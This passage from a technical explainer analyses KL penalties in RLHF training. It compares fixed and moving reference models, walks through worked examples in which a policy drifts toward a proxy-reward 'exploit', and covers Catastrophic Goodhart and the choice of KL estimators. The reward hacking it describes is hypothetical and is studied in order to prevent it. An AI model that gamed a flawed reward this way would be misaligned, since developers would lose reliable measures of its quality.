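| Ordinary answer | 60.0% | 32.2% | 8.0% | 0.7% |
| Better answer | 39.0% | 57.0% | 38.3% | 8.8% |
| Exploit | 1.0% | 10.8% | 53.7% | 90.6% |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.42 | 0.89 | 1.99 | 2.80 |
| KL to the SFT model (nats) | 0 | 0.27 | 1.97 | 3.92 |
| KL to the current reference (nats) | – | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

If the SFT model remained the reference, the policy would stay at the round 1 figures however long training continued. With a moving reference, the better answer becomes the most common one in the first round, which looks like a success, but the next two rounds nearly eliminate that answer. The mean proxy reward rises in all three rounds.

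If the training code reports only the KL it penalises, a developer sees only the last row. The KL in that row falls between the second and third rounds because the policy already writes the exploit more than half the time and has little room left to move. A developer might mistake this fall for the run settling down. The third round raises the exploit's probability from 53.7% to 90.6%, which is less than double, but 90.6% is about ninety times the probability under the SFT model. The per-round figures add up to only 1.20 nats, less than a third of the actual distance from the SFT model.

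A better choice of β would not have helped much. With a fixed reference, the share of the better answer peaks at 57.4%, when β is about 0.88. A weaker penalty favours the exploit and a stronger one favours the ordinary answer, so raising the share further requires a more accurate reward.

With only three responses, the KL from the SFT model cannot exceed 4.6 nats, the value for a policy that always writes the exploit. For a language model, it can grow much larger. Suppose the rewards of the SFT model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each round then raises the mean reward by σ²/β and leaves the policy σ²/(2β²) nats from its current reference. After i rounds, the KL from the SFT model is i² times that amount. If σ and β are both 1, the KL from the current reference is 0.5 nats in every round, but after ten rounds the KL from the SFT model is 50 nats. The KL can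 grow faster than the linear limit here because a normal distribution has no finite range R.

In this case the mean reward is also proportional to the square root of the KL from the SFT model. Bai and colleagues observed approximately this relationship in real RLHF runs in 2022, and Korbak and colleagues list it among the findings that their account did not yet explain. The normal case is only a simple model of real rewards, but this agreement suggests that the formula for the best policy is a reasonable guide to how reward and KL grow together.

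Rewards with only two values behave differently. If a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of every correct response grows by the same factor, so their relative proportions never change. Over repeated rounds, the policy approaches the SFT model with its wrong answers removed. The KL of that limit from the SFT model is −log p, where p is the SFT model's success rate on the prompt, or 3.5 nats for a prompt it solves 3% of the time. A single round with β at 0.1 already raises the success rate on such a prompt to 99.9%, so further resets of the reference add almost nothing. Even if the program wrongly accepts some responses, they keep their original share of the accepted ones. This is another reason a moving reference, or no penalty at all, is less dangerous when a program checks the answers. Any drift in style in such runs must come from imperfect training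 or from other parts of the reward, such as points for format.

### When the reward model changes between rounds

Many projects collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model between rounds. Call the successive reward models r₁, r₂ and so on. The two kinds of reference then lead to different policies, and adjusting β no longer makes them equal:

moving reference: policy = SFT · exp( ( r₁ + r₂ + … + rᵢ )/β ) / Z

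fixed reference: policy = SFT · exp( rᵢ/β ) / Z

With a moving reference, every reward model the project has used still influences the policy, whereas with a fixed reference only the latest one does, provided that training runs long enough to undo the effects of the earlier ones.

Suppose that labelers notice the exploit after the first round, and the retrained reward model gives the three responses 0, 1 and 0. With a fixed reference, the second round cuts the exploit from 10.8% to 0.6% and raises the better answer to 63.5%. With a moving reference, the rewards from both rounds add up. The exploit falls only to 5.5%, because the first reward model's error still counts, but the better answer reaches 78.3%, because both models rewarded it. A third round with the moving reference and the corrected reward model brings the exploit to 2.3% and the better answer to 90.7%.

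Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, found a similar effect in general reinforcement learning. They studied algorithms that repeatedly estimate q-values, the total future reward to expect from taking a given action in a given state. They proved that a KL penalty towards the previous policy implicitly averages the q-values from all rounds, so the final performance depends on an average of the estimation errors instead of their accumulated total. In RLHF, the sum r₁ + … + rᵢ is i times the average reward, so i rounds with a moving reference have the same best policy as a fixed reference with the average of all the reward models and a coefficient of β/i.

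How much this helps depends on whether the errors differ between rounds. If each reward model's error is independent of the others', the true reward in the sum grows in proportion to i, while the error grows only in proportion to the square root of i. After four rounds, the ratio of true reward to error is twice what it was after one. If the errors repeat, they accumulate as fast as the true reward. Labelers who favour long answers in one round will probably favour them in the next, and retraining on mostly the same comparisons reproduces mostly the same mistakes. With an unchanged reward model, none of the error averages out, as the three-response example shows. The theorem also covers errors in estimating future rewards, not errors in the reward itself. Vieillard and colleagues note that some of its assumptions fail for neural networks, so they added a large set of experiments.

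Developers can get the averaging without the extra drift by keeping the old reward models and training against the average of their scores, with the SFT model as a fixed reference and any β they like. This requires running several reward models at once.

### A reference that moves gradually

An EMA reference avoids sudden resets by keeping a fraction η of its old value at each update and taking the remaining 1 − η from the current policy. In practice, EMA references average the models' weights and usually update long before the policy reaches its optimum. The algebra is easier for an idealised version that averages log probabilities and updates only once the policy reaches its optimum.

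In that version, the policy's log probabilities differ from the reference's by r/β, apart from a constant. Moving the reference a fraction 1 − η of the way towards the policy therefore adds (1 − η) · r/β to the reference's log probabilities, and the next best policy moves outward by the same amount. After k updates,

policy = SFT · exp( ( 1 + k · (1 − η) ) · r/β ) / Z

With η at 0, an EMA reference is the same as the per-round reset. With η at 0.9, ten updates have the effect of one reset, so in the three-response example the exploit reaches 53.7% after 10 updates and 90.6% after 20. With η at 0.99, reaching the same figures takes 100 and 200 updates. An EMA slows the drift by a constant factor but never stops it. That may be enough in a run of fixed length, where η is another way to control how far the policy moves in total, but an open-ended run still reaches the same outcome later.

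### Penalties towards both models

Developers can also charge for both distances at once, with a coefficient a for the KL to the SFT model and a coefficient b for the KL to the previous policy. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* solved the general problem of several references exactly, where earlier work had optimised an approximation. As the 2025 paper shows, a weighted set of KL penalties equals a single penalty towards a blend of the references, plus a constant. The blend is a weighted geometric mean, so a response that any one reference considers very unlikely stays fairly unlikely in the blend. With two references, the best policy in the next round is

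next policy = SFT^( a/(a+b) ) · previous policy^( b/(a+b) ) · exp( r/(a+b) ) / Z

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, use the same update in the theoretical version of their algorithm. (The "reset" in the title means starting generation from a partly written response in a dataset, and has nothing to do with replacing the reference.)

To see where repeated rounds lead, write the current policy as SFT · exp( c · r ), leaving out the normalising constant. The update replaces c with (b · c + 1)/(a + b). Starting from c = 0, the value after t rounds is

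c = (1/a) · ( 1 − ( b/(a+b) )^t )

which approaches 1/a. The policy converges to SFT · exp( r/a ), exactly where a fixed reference with coefficient a would lead, and b has no effect on the destination. It affects only the speed. With a and b both at 1, the exploit in the example reaches 3.5% after one round, 6.2% after two and 8.2% after three, on its way to 10.8%. With b at 9, the policy needs about seven rounds to cover half the distance in c.

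PPO with a KL penalty towards the SFT model roughly follows this pattern, with clipping in the role of b. If a is zero, only the moving reference remains, and c grows by 1/b every round without limit.

A very small a is not much better. With a = 0.01 and b = 1, the policy does converge, but to SFT · exp(100 · r), and for the first few dozen rounds it follows nearly the same path as it would with no SFT penalty.

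When the reward model changes between rounds, the combination keeps some of the benefit of averaging. Each older reward model's influence is multiplied by b/(a+b) every round, and the influences sum to at most 1/a. The policy therefore follows a weighted average that favours recent reward models. If rewards lie in a range of width R, the policy stays within R/a nats of the SFT model. The exploit that labelers caught after round one would fade, though more slowly than under a fixed reference.

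The convergence theorem of Chang and colleagues uses a looser limit, which grows in proportion to the number of updates even though the penalty towards the SFT model is always present. The theorem still shows that weakening this penalty reduces the loss from incomplete optimisation but widens the region in which the reward model has to be accurate.

### Rounds that stop early

All of these formulas assume that each round reaches its optimum, which real rounds rarely do. Under a fixed reference, a policy that starts as a copy of the SFT model and stops early has usually moved only part of the distance that β allows. Under a moving reference, stopping early also weakens the penalty. Immediately after a reset, the policy and the reference are identical, so the KL and its average gradient are both zero, and the penalty has no effect until the policy moves away. If developers reset after every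 update, the penalty never takes effect, just as if β were zero. With short rounds, the learning rate and the number of updates may affect the total drift more than β does.

The formulas also count responses that the policy may never produce during training. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million under the SFT model and scores 10 units more than any other response. With β at 0.5, the best policy produces it more than 99% of the time. A run that samples 30,000 responses will probably never encounter it and will end with a much more sensible policy. Resets can remove this accidental protection, because each round begins by sampling from a policy that training has already pushed some way towards the responses the proxy overrates. Neural networks add another complication, since raising the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones, including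 responses to other prompts.

The training loss in *REBEL* suggests a way to check how close a round has come to its optimum. At the optimum, for any two responses to the same prompt, β times the difference between their log policy-to-reference ratios equals the difference between their rewards. If the first quantity is on average only a third of the second, the policy has moved about a third as far in that round as the formula predicts.

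Distance from the reference also doesn't determine quality. Chang and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts using three methods, then measured how far each policy had moved from the SFT model and how often GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones. DPO moved the policy 37.3 nats and won 52.6% of comparisons. PPO moved it 16.3 nats and won 62.3%. Their own method, which starts every generation in training partway through a human-written summary, moved it 16.8 nats and won 70.2%. PPO and their method ended about equally far from the SFT model, but their win rates differed by about eight points.

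### When a small KL permits a large exploit

A strong penalty towards the SFT model doesn't always limit the damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it does depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare among the reference's own responses. Those rewards are heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, for any target average reward, however high, some policy reaches it with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

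The proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of extremely high-scoring responses by a tiny amount. Suppose that a reference response scores above t with probability 1/t², for t of at least 1. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a hundred million responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses gains more than 10 units of mean reward, at a KL of about 0.01 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million once in a hundred thousand responses gains at least as much, at a KL of about 0.00015 nats. If errors in the reward model cause these extreme scores, true quality hardly changes on average, because the policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time, though an individual exploit could still do harm.

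The formula for the best policy fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference's responses, and for such a reward it is infinite however large β is, so no best policy exists. Capping the reward prevents this, because a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed.

With light tails, a small KL permits only a small gain in proxy reward. If the error is also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty makes the true quality of the best policy rise without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates length makes errors that depend systematically on the response.

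They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger one's scores on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous, but random strings poorly represent what a language model writes. The team then searched adversarially for strings with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and its probability under Llama was about e^−1340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 units of reward. For these reward models, then, the search found no way to gain a large reward at a small KL divergence, as the theorem describes.

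Two reward models are a small sample, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. The low-KL policies in the theorem are also only one family of high-scoring policies, and ordinary training might never produce them. But the theorem applies to whichever model serves as the reference, so keeping the SFT model fixed does not rule out such policies. If a policy's KL from the SFT model is 0.01 nats, its typical behaviour has barely changed, but a developer still needs to check its highest-scoring responses.

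## Computing the penalty during training

Computing the KL divergence between two language models exactly would require summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it from responses just sampled from the policy. Some common ways of doing this apply a different penalty from the one in the objective.

### One training step

With a KL penalty, a typical step runs as follows.

1. The rollout policy writes a response to a prompt, and the code records the probability of each token.
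2. The code runs the reference over the finished response and records the probability the reference gives to each of the same tokens.
3. For each token, the code subtracts the reference's log probability from the policy's. This gives the token's log-ratio, and the sum over all tokens is the log-ratio of the whole response.
4. The code converts the log-ratios into a penalty and multiplies it by β. It then subtracts the result from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.
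5. The optimiser updates the policy and leaves the reference alone.

The reference needs much less memory than the policy. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reference takes 14 GB. The policy takes about 112 GB in a common set-up, because training also stores gradients, a high-precision copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages. Running a model over a text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a training update takes about six, so the reference adds about a third to the computation for one update. These figures are rules of thumb. Generating the responses often takes longer than running the reference or updating the policy, because the policy generates tokens one at a time while the reference processes them in parallel.

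A moving reference needs about as much memory as a fixed one. Zhang and Ba (2026) point out in *EMA Policy Gradient* that an EMA reference needs no extra set of weights, since any KL penalty already requires a stored reference. Developers need more memory if they also keep the SFT model loaded to measure total drift. Both options need little extra memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights on top of a frozen model. Switching off the added weights recovers the frozen model for use as a fixed reference, and a moving reference needs only a saved copy of the added weights.

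### Three estimates of the KL

At each position, the code could compute the KL exactly by comparing the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, storing those numbers for a 1,000-token response takes about 300 MB per model at two bytes each. Most implementations therefore keep only the probabilities of the token that the policy actually wrote. Let w be the reference's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Three estimates are in common use, under names from a blog post by John Schulman, one of the inventors of PPO:

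k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ · (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w

Suppose the policy writes "certainly" at one position and "perhaps" at another, with these probabilities:

| | "certainly" | "perhaps" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy probability | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Reference probability | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| w | 0.1 | 50 |
| k1 | 2.30 | −3.91 |
| k2 | 2.65 | 7.65 |
| k3 | 1.40 | 45.09 |

k1 is the log-ratio itself. Its average over the policy's own tokens is the KL, so it is an unbiased estimate, but individual values can be negative and vary a lot. k3 adds w − 1, which averages zero over the policy's tokens, so k3 is unbiased too. It is never negative, and it varies much less than k1 when the two models are close. k2 is also never negative, but its average is only approximately the KL.

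The "perhaps" column shows how k3 can become very large. The policy has almost stopped using a word that the reference uses half the time, so w is 50. If the policy's probability falls further, to 0.001, w becomes 500 and k3 becomes about 493. Because the policy writes the word so rarely, the word's contribution to the expected k3 rises only from 0.45 to 0.49 nats, but the occasional sample that contains it dominates the average for its batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the variance of w equals the chi-squared divergence between the models, which can become very large when the policy gives low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference.

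A simpler way to get a non-negative estimate is to replace negative values of k1 with zero, as AlpacaFarm, a framework for RLHF experiments, does. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that this reduces variance but biases the estimate. For example, if the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference gives each 0.5, the true KL is 0.368 nats, but the clamped estimate averages 0.529.

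### In the reward or in the loss

InstructGPT subtracts the penalty from the reward. The code treats the penalty as a fixed number, and the algorithm makes responses with a high reward after the subtraction more likely, as it would with any other reward. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. The code differentiates that term directly, so its gradient changes the policy's probabilities without passing through the reward.

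GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which affects the two placements differently. With the penalty in the loss, the division rescales the reward but not the penalty. If half of 16 responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles the reward differences. If only one is correct, the division multiplies them by about four, so the same β is half as strong relative to the reward as in the first case.

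When the penalty is part of the reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel β. If all 16 responses are wrong, their combined scores differ only because of the KL penalty. The division scales those differences to a standard size, so a tiny β affects the update as much as a large one. Algorithms that subtract the group's mean without dividing, such as Dr. GRPO, avoid this problem.

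The placements also differ when the responses come from a slightly older policy. PPO's probability ratio corrects for this mismatch, and a penalty inside the reward gets the correction automatically. A penalty in the loss needs its own correction, which Liu and colleagues say most implementations leave out. Correcting for a whole response means multiplying the ratios of all its tokens, and the product can be very large or very small. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. Practical implementations therefore correct each token separately, which leaves some error.

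### How the penalty assigns blame to tokens

A token can affect the KL by being unlikely under the reference or by leading the policy into later text that is unlikely under the reference. A sequence-level penalty counts both effects, while a token-level penalty counts only the first.

If a response has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.1, 2.3 and 1.5, a sequence-level penalty gives the first token a weight of 3.9, the sum of all three, and gives the other two weights of 3.8 and 1.5. A token-level penalty weights each token by its own log-ratio, so the first token's weight is only 0.1, even if it made the other two likely. Neither penalty includes earlier log-ratios in a token's weight, because a token can't change what came before it. Shen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for rewards.

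InstructGPT-style code often subtracts a separate penalty at every token, but that doesn't make the penalty token-level. PPO's advantage for each token also includes the rewards that follow, so later penalties still count against earlier tokens. The penalty is token-level when the code differentiates each token's KL separately in the loss, as GRPO does.

The difference grows with response length. If the log-ratios in a 1,000-token response average 0.01, the first token has a weight of about 10 under a sequence-level penalty and 0.01 under a token-level one. A β that suits one method can be far too strong or too weak for the other.

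Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the token-level version a partial gradient at best, because it omits each token's effect on later ones. Zhang and Ba agree with the mathematics but prefer the token-level version for reasoning and tool use, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. Their main evidence is that WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty and an EMA reference, scored far below ordinary GRPO on search tasks. WARP as published also merges the weights of separately trained policies, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole gap.

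### Why an unbiased value can give a biased gradient

The policy affects the average KL in two places. It determines the log-ratio of each response, and it determines how often each response occurs. The full gradient therefore has two terms. For an unbiased estimate k,

gradient of KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log policy ]

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. Putting k in the loss gives only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. Putting k in the reward gives only the second.

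For k1, the first term is zero. For a policy that gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the first probability increases k1 at a rate of 1/0.9 = 1.11 when the sample is the first answer and decreases it at a rate of 1/0.1 = 10 when the sample is the second. The average is 0.9 · 1.11 − 0.1 · 10 = 0, while the true KL against a reference of 0.5 each rises at a rate of 2.20. A k1 penalty in the loss therefore adds noise but does not move the policy towards the reference on average, whatever the reference is. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, because the term this omits is zero.

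The table gives the factor by which each version of the penalty multiplies the gradient of the sampled token's log probability, ignoring later tokens. A positive factor pushes the token's probability down and a negative one pushes it up. The last column reports training runs from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025).

| Penalty | "certainly" | "perhaps" | Result of training |
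|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 2.30 | −3.91 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 2.30 | −3.91 | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | 1.40 | 45.09 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.90 | −49 | Stable |
| k3 in both | 2.30 | −3.91 | Stable |

k3 in the reward treats the rare word "perhaps" as an expensive mistake and makes it rarer still, although the reference favours it. That raises w, and the next sample of the word costs even more. This probably explains the collapses, and it fits the derivation by Shah and colleagues, in which the error in the gradient pushes the policy away from the reference. Adding k3 to the loss as well cancels the error exactly (45.09 − 49 = −3.91).

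k3 in the loss, the version GRPO uses, does pull the policy towards the reference, but along the gradient of the forward KL. It pushes back only weakly against "certainly", and its factor can never exceed 1 however much the policy overuses a word. For "perhaps", its pull is more than twelve times the correct one.

The best policy changes too. For a single choice with a forward KL penalty, Tang and Munos give it as

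best policy(y) = β · reference(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

where λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with three responses and β at 1, the reverse KL let the exploit reach 10.8%. The forward KL lets it reach 60.8%, and after one reset of the reference it reaches 87%, compared with 53.7% under the reverse KL. The forward KL mainly charges for abandoning what the reference does, so a new habit is cheap as long as the old ones keep some probability. GRPO applies the penalty token by token to text from the policy, so this formula describes its behaviour only loosely. But developers shouldn't assume that the exponential formula for the best policy holds for GRPO-style code.

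### What the papers recommend

Liu and colleagues recommend putting k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, and prove that the two have the same average gradient when the policy trains on responses it has just generated. Their proof treats a whole response as one action. If the code computes k2 separately for each token, k2 in the loss gives the token-level gradient, while k1 in the reward still gives the sequence-level gradient.

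One paper tested the estimates in the loss by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with β at 0.5. The run with k1 was almost indistinguishable from one with no penalty. Both k2 and k3 restrained the policy, but k2 kept it closer to the reference than k3 did, with slightly higher entropy and less variation in reward. For maximum stability, the paper suggests penalties whose gradient factor is bounded above and below.

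Shah and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with each of the two stable single placements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss gave Qwen average relative gains of 6% on maths tests and 19% on college science questions. Llama's gains were 16% and 4%. At β = 0.1, every version with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss, with k1 in the reward doing best on maths and k3 in both the reward and the loss doing best on science.

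Those results support k1 in the reward over GRPO's default for developers who use a KL penalty, but they don't show that developers should use one. Larger values of β lowered scores, and training without a penalty did best in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the responses come from a policy several updates old. Some of those runs became unstable without a penalty, and both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised them.

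Zhang and Ba recommend keeping the penalty in the loss and correcting its estimate. Their simplest correction, k4, treats k1 as a fixed number and multiplies it by a ratio that always equals 1 but has the same gradient as the log probability. k4 therefore has the same value as k1 and the correct token-level gradient. Multiplying k3 by the same ratio also gives the correct token-level gradient, provided the code still differentiates k3 itself. The gradient then includes both of its terms, as it does when k3 is in both the reward and the loss.

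Their other proposal, the top-k estimator, uses more of the information in each forward pass by computing the KL exactly over the k most probable tokens at each position and estimating the rest from one extra sampled token. It is unbiased for any k, and with k at 32 it stores a tiny fraction of the vocabulary. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) also reduces variance without adding bias, by averaging over the possible next tokens at each position instead of relying on the one the policy sampled.

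In search tasks with an EMA reference, Zhang and Ba's policy averaged 34.8% with k3, 36.4% with the top-k reverse KL and 42.3% with the top-k forward KL. k3 in the loss already follows the forward KL's gradient on average, so the top-k forward version's gain over k3 probably comes from less noise. The forward version also beat the reverse one, which counts against the view that GRPO's default underperforms because it follows the wrong divergence. Adding a term that spreads probability more widely raised the reverse version to 42.5%, so its main weakness may have been low entropy.

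The papers' entropy results also conflict. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, while Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 than with k3. k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss should behave alike, so the conflict may come from sequence-level versus token-level credit assignment, or from differences in models and settings. Shah and colleagues say that neither entropy nor the forward KL directly explains why k1 scored better.

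Anyone judging a run should check which KL estimate it uses and whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss, as well as the value of β. OpenRLHF, VeRL and SkyRL, three common training libraries, can all put the k1 estimate in the reward. According to Lambert, Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, applies the penalty directly in the loss with a constant β of 0.05.

### How the reference affects the error

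All of these estimates are most accurate in absolute terms when the policy is close to the reference. With w near 1, −log w is close to 1 − w, so k3 in the loss has nearly the correct gradient. Far from the reference, −log w and 1 − w are no longer close. The table again uses a prompt with two answers, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference, and compares a policy that has barely moved from the reference with one that almost never gives one of the answers.

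| | Policy 0.55 and 0.45 | Policy 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True KL (nats) | 0.005 | 0.637 |
| Standard deviation of k1 | 0.100 | 0.457 |
| Standard deviation of k3 | 0.0007 | 4.47 |
| Samples for a 10% standard error, k1 | about 40,000 | about 50 |
| Samples for a 10% standard error, k3 | 2 | about 4,900 |

When the policy is near the reference, k3 is about 150 times less noisy than k1, but it is about ten times noisier when the policy is far away. Frequent resets keep the policy near the reference, whereas a long run with a fixed reference can take it far away. This makes k3 a good way to measure distance from a recently reset reference, while k1 is safer for an SFT model that the policy has moved far from.

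Tang and Munos found the same dependence on distance in language models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MATH reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference whether they used the correct gradient or put k3 in the loss. The policy had stayed close to the reference, where the forward and reverse KL nearly agree. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. These two models start far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, but k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Sequence-level gradients reduced it faster than the token-level gradient, especially with variance reduction.

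Imitating a larger model differs from reinforcement learning with a distant reference, and Tang and Munos only speculate that long reinforcement learning runs would show a similar gap. If they do, resetting the reference would make k3 in the loss behave more like the intended penalty, but it would also allow more total drift. Correcting the estimate fixes the gradient without moving the reference. Neither change removes the error from training on old responses, which depends on how much the current policy differs from the rollout policy.

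## Keeping the supervised model as the fixed reference

Developers who keep the SFT model as a fixed reference have to decide which checkpoint to copy, how large to make β and when to stop training.

### Choosing the checkpoint and β

The reference is normally the checkpoint from which the policy starts, so the KL should be zero at the first step. If it is clearly higher, the two models are running with different settings. Ziegler and colleagues avoided two such differences. They wanted to sample at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, which concentrate probability on the more likely tokens, so they built the temperature into the starting model and then ran everything at a temperature of 1. They also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have made identical models produce different probabilities.

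Flaws in the starting checkpoint can survive reinforcement learning. When Ziegler's team started from a supervised summariser, they judged 8 of 30 summaries accurate before reinforcement learning and 11 of 30 after it. The summariser's low initial score was mostly due to bad paraphrasing, which further training barely corrected. When the team started from the pretrained model instead, they judged 26 of 30 summaries accurate, but the trained policy copied whole sentences in 71% of cases on Reddit posts, compared with 6% for the policy trained from the summariser.

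To choose β, developers can train from the same checkpoint with several values, each about three times the last (0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3), and plot quality against KL from the SFT model. They need to measure quality with human judgments, a stronger judge or a benchmark that the reward doesn't include. The proxy reward is misleading for this purpose because it usually keeps rising as the penalty weakens. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) measures quality by a reward model's score on held-out prompts, but it uses the plot to compare its algorithm with PPO, and the score is enough for that.

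Ziegler's team found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, so one run per value of β may not be enough. A sweep of short runs can also favour a β that is too small for the full run. On a task with a known reward, the team estimated the best possible reward at each KL by reweighting many samples from the reference. After 2 million continuations, the length of their main runs, the policies' rewards were still well below this estimate, and longer training closed most of the gap.

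Developers can stop a run when held-out quality stops improving. Quality may peak long before the KL settles, as Gao's gold scores did, so they should save checkpoints and keep the best one.

### Holding the KL at a target

Because the same β led to different KLs, Ziegler's team let β vary in some experiments and fixed the KL instead. After each measurement, their controller computes

error = clip( (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2 )

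new β = β · ( 1 + 0.1 · error )

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%, for example from 0.100 to 0.102. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double.

At the start of a run the KL is near zero, so the controller lowers β by 2% at every update until the KL comes within 20% of the target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its initial value and takes about another 100 to recover. In the meantime the KL can overshoot the target.

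The main advantage of a KL target is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards double, the controller eventually doubles β and the KL settles at the same value. The target still depends on the task and the response length. For continuations of 24 tokens, Ziegler's team used 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. The controller also weakens the penalty whenever the KL is below target, which pushes the KL up toward the target even if quality peaked halfway there. Developers therefore have to sweep over targets instead of β.

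The method is still in use. *ClaHF* (2026) trains a classifier with a frozen supervised model as the reference. A classifier has only a few possible outputs, so the KL is easy to compute exactly.

### Why a published β rarely transfers

The table includes two values for DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) gives the value used to train Zephyr and Tulu 2, two families of open chat models. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the values tried for DPO-style methods that divide log probabilities by response length.

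| Recipe | β | Source of the reward | Where β acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler, news articles | 0.1 | Reward model, variance 1 | Reward |
| Ziegler, Reddit posts | 0.03 | Reward model, variance 1 | Reward |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | Mostly rules | GRPO loss |
| Zephyr, Tulu 2 | 0.1 | Preference pairs | DPO loss |
| Length-normalised methods in Yuan | 2 or 10 | Preference pairs | Loss, per-token average |

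Reward scale accounts for some of the spread, since doubling every reward halves the effect of β, but response length accounts for more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the KL penalty accumulates over the tokens. Suppose the policy differs from the reference by 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.1. The total penalty is then 0.12 units of reward for a 24-token continuation and 10 for a 2,000-token chain of reasoning.

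GRPO's loss averages over the tokens of each response, so the penalty for the same drift is 0.005 at either length. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason reasoning recipes often put the penalty in the loss. The averaging also means that long responses do not explain DeepSeek's small coefficient, which made the penalty weak by any measure.

Length normalisation explains the last row of the table. A β of 2 on a per-token average has the same effect as a β of 0.01 on the sum over a 200-token response.

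### Reasons to keep the reference fixed

Developers can test an SFT model thoroughly before they freeze it. Every KL reading then measures distance from the same model, so readings can be compared within a run and across runs. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) says the penalty has two purposes, to limit reward hacking and to preserve the reference's existing knowledge. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), this knowledge includes fluency, the ability to follow instructions and a sense of which responses are reasonable.

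β also limits the total distance. The best policy's limit of R/β nats from the SFT model, where R is the width of the range of rewards, stays the same even if a run is left going over a weekend.

The reward model is most accurate on text like its training data. In some of Ziegler's runs, every human comparison was between responses from the reference. Staying near this original data was enough for the simpler writing-style tasks, where labelers comparing the resulting policies with ones trained on newly collected comparisons split 50–50 on sentiment and 48–52 on description. In summarisation, labelers preferred the policies trained with continued collection in about 65% of cases. When developers keep collecting data, the range of text on which the reward model is accurate shifts with the policy and may no longer be centred on the SFT model's outputs.

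Even at its best, the KL penalty only limits how far the policy can exploit a flawed reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximises that reward within the permitted distance of the reference.

### When the penalty stops learning

Penalizing drift from a fixed SFT model also limits how much the policy can learn. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the SFT model's odds of success by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the SFT model solves a problem 3% of the time, training under that objective should not raise the rate above 7.8%, however long it runs.

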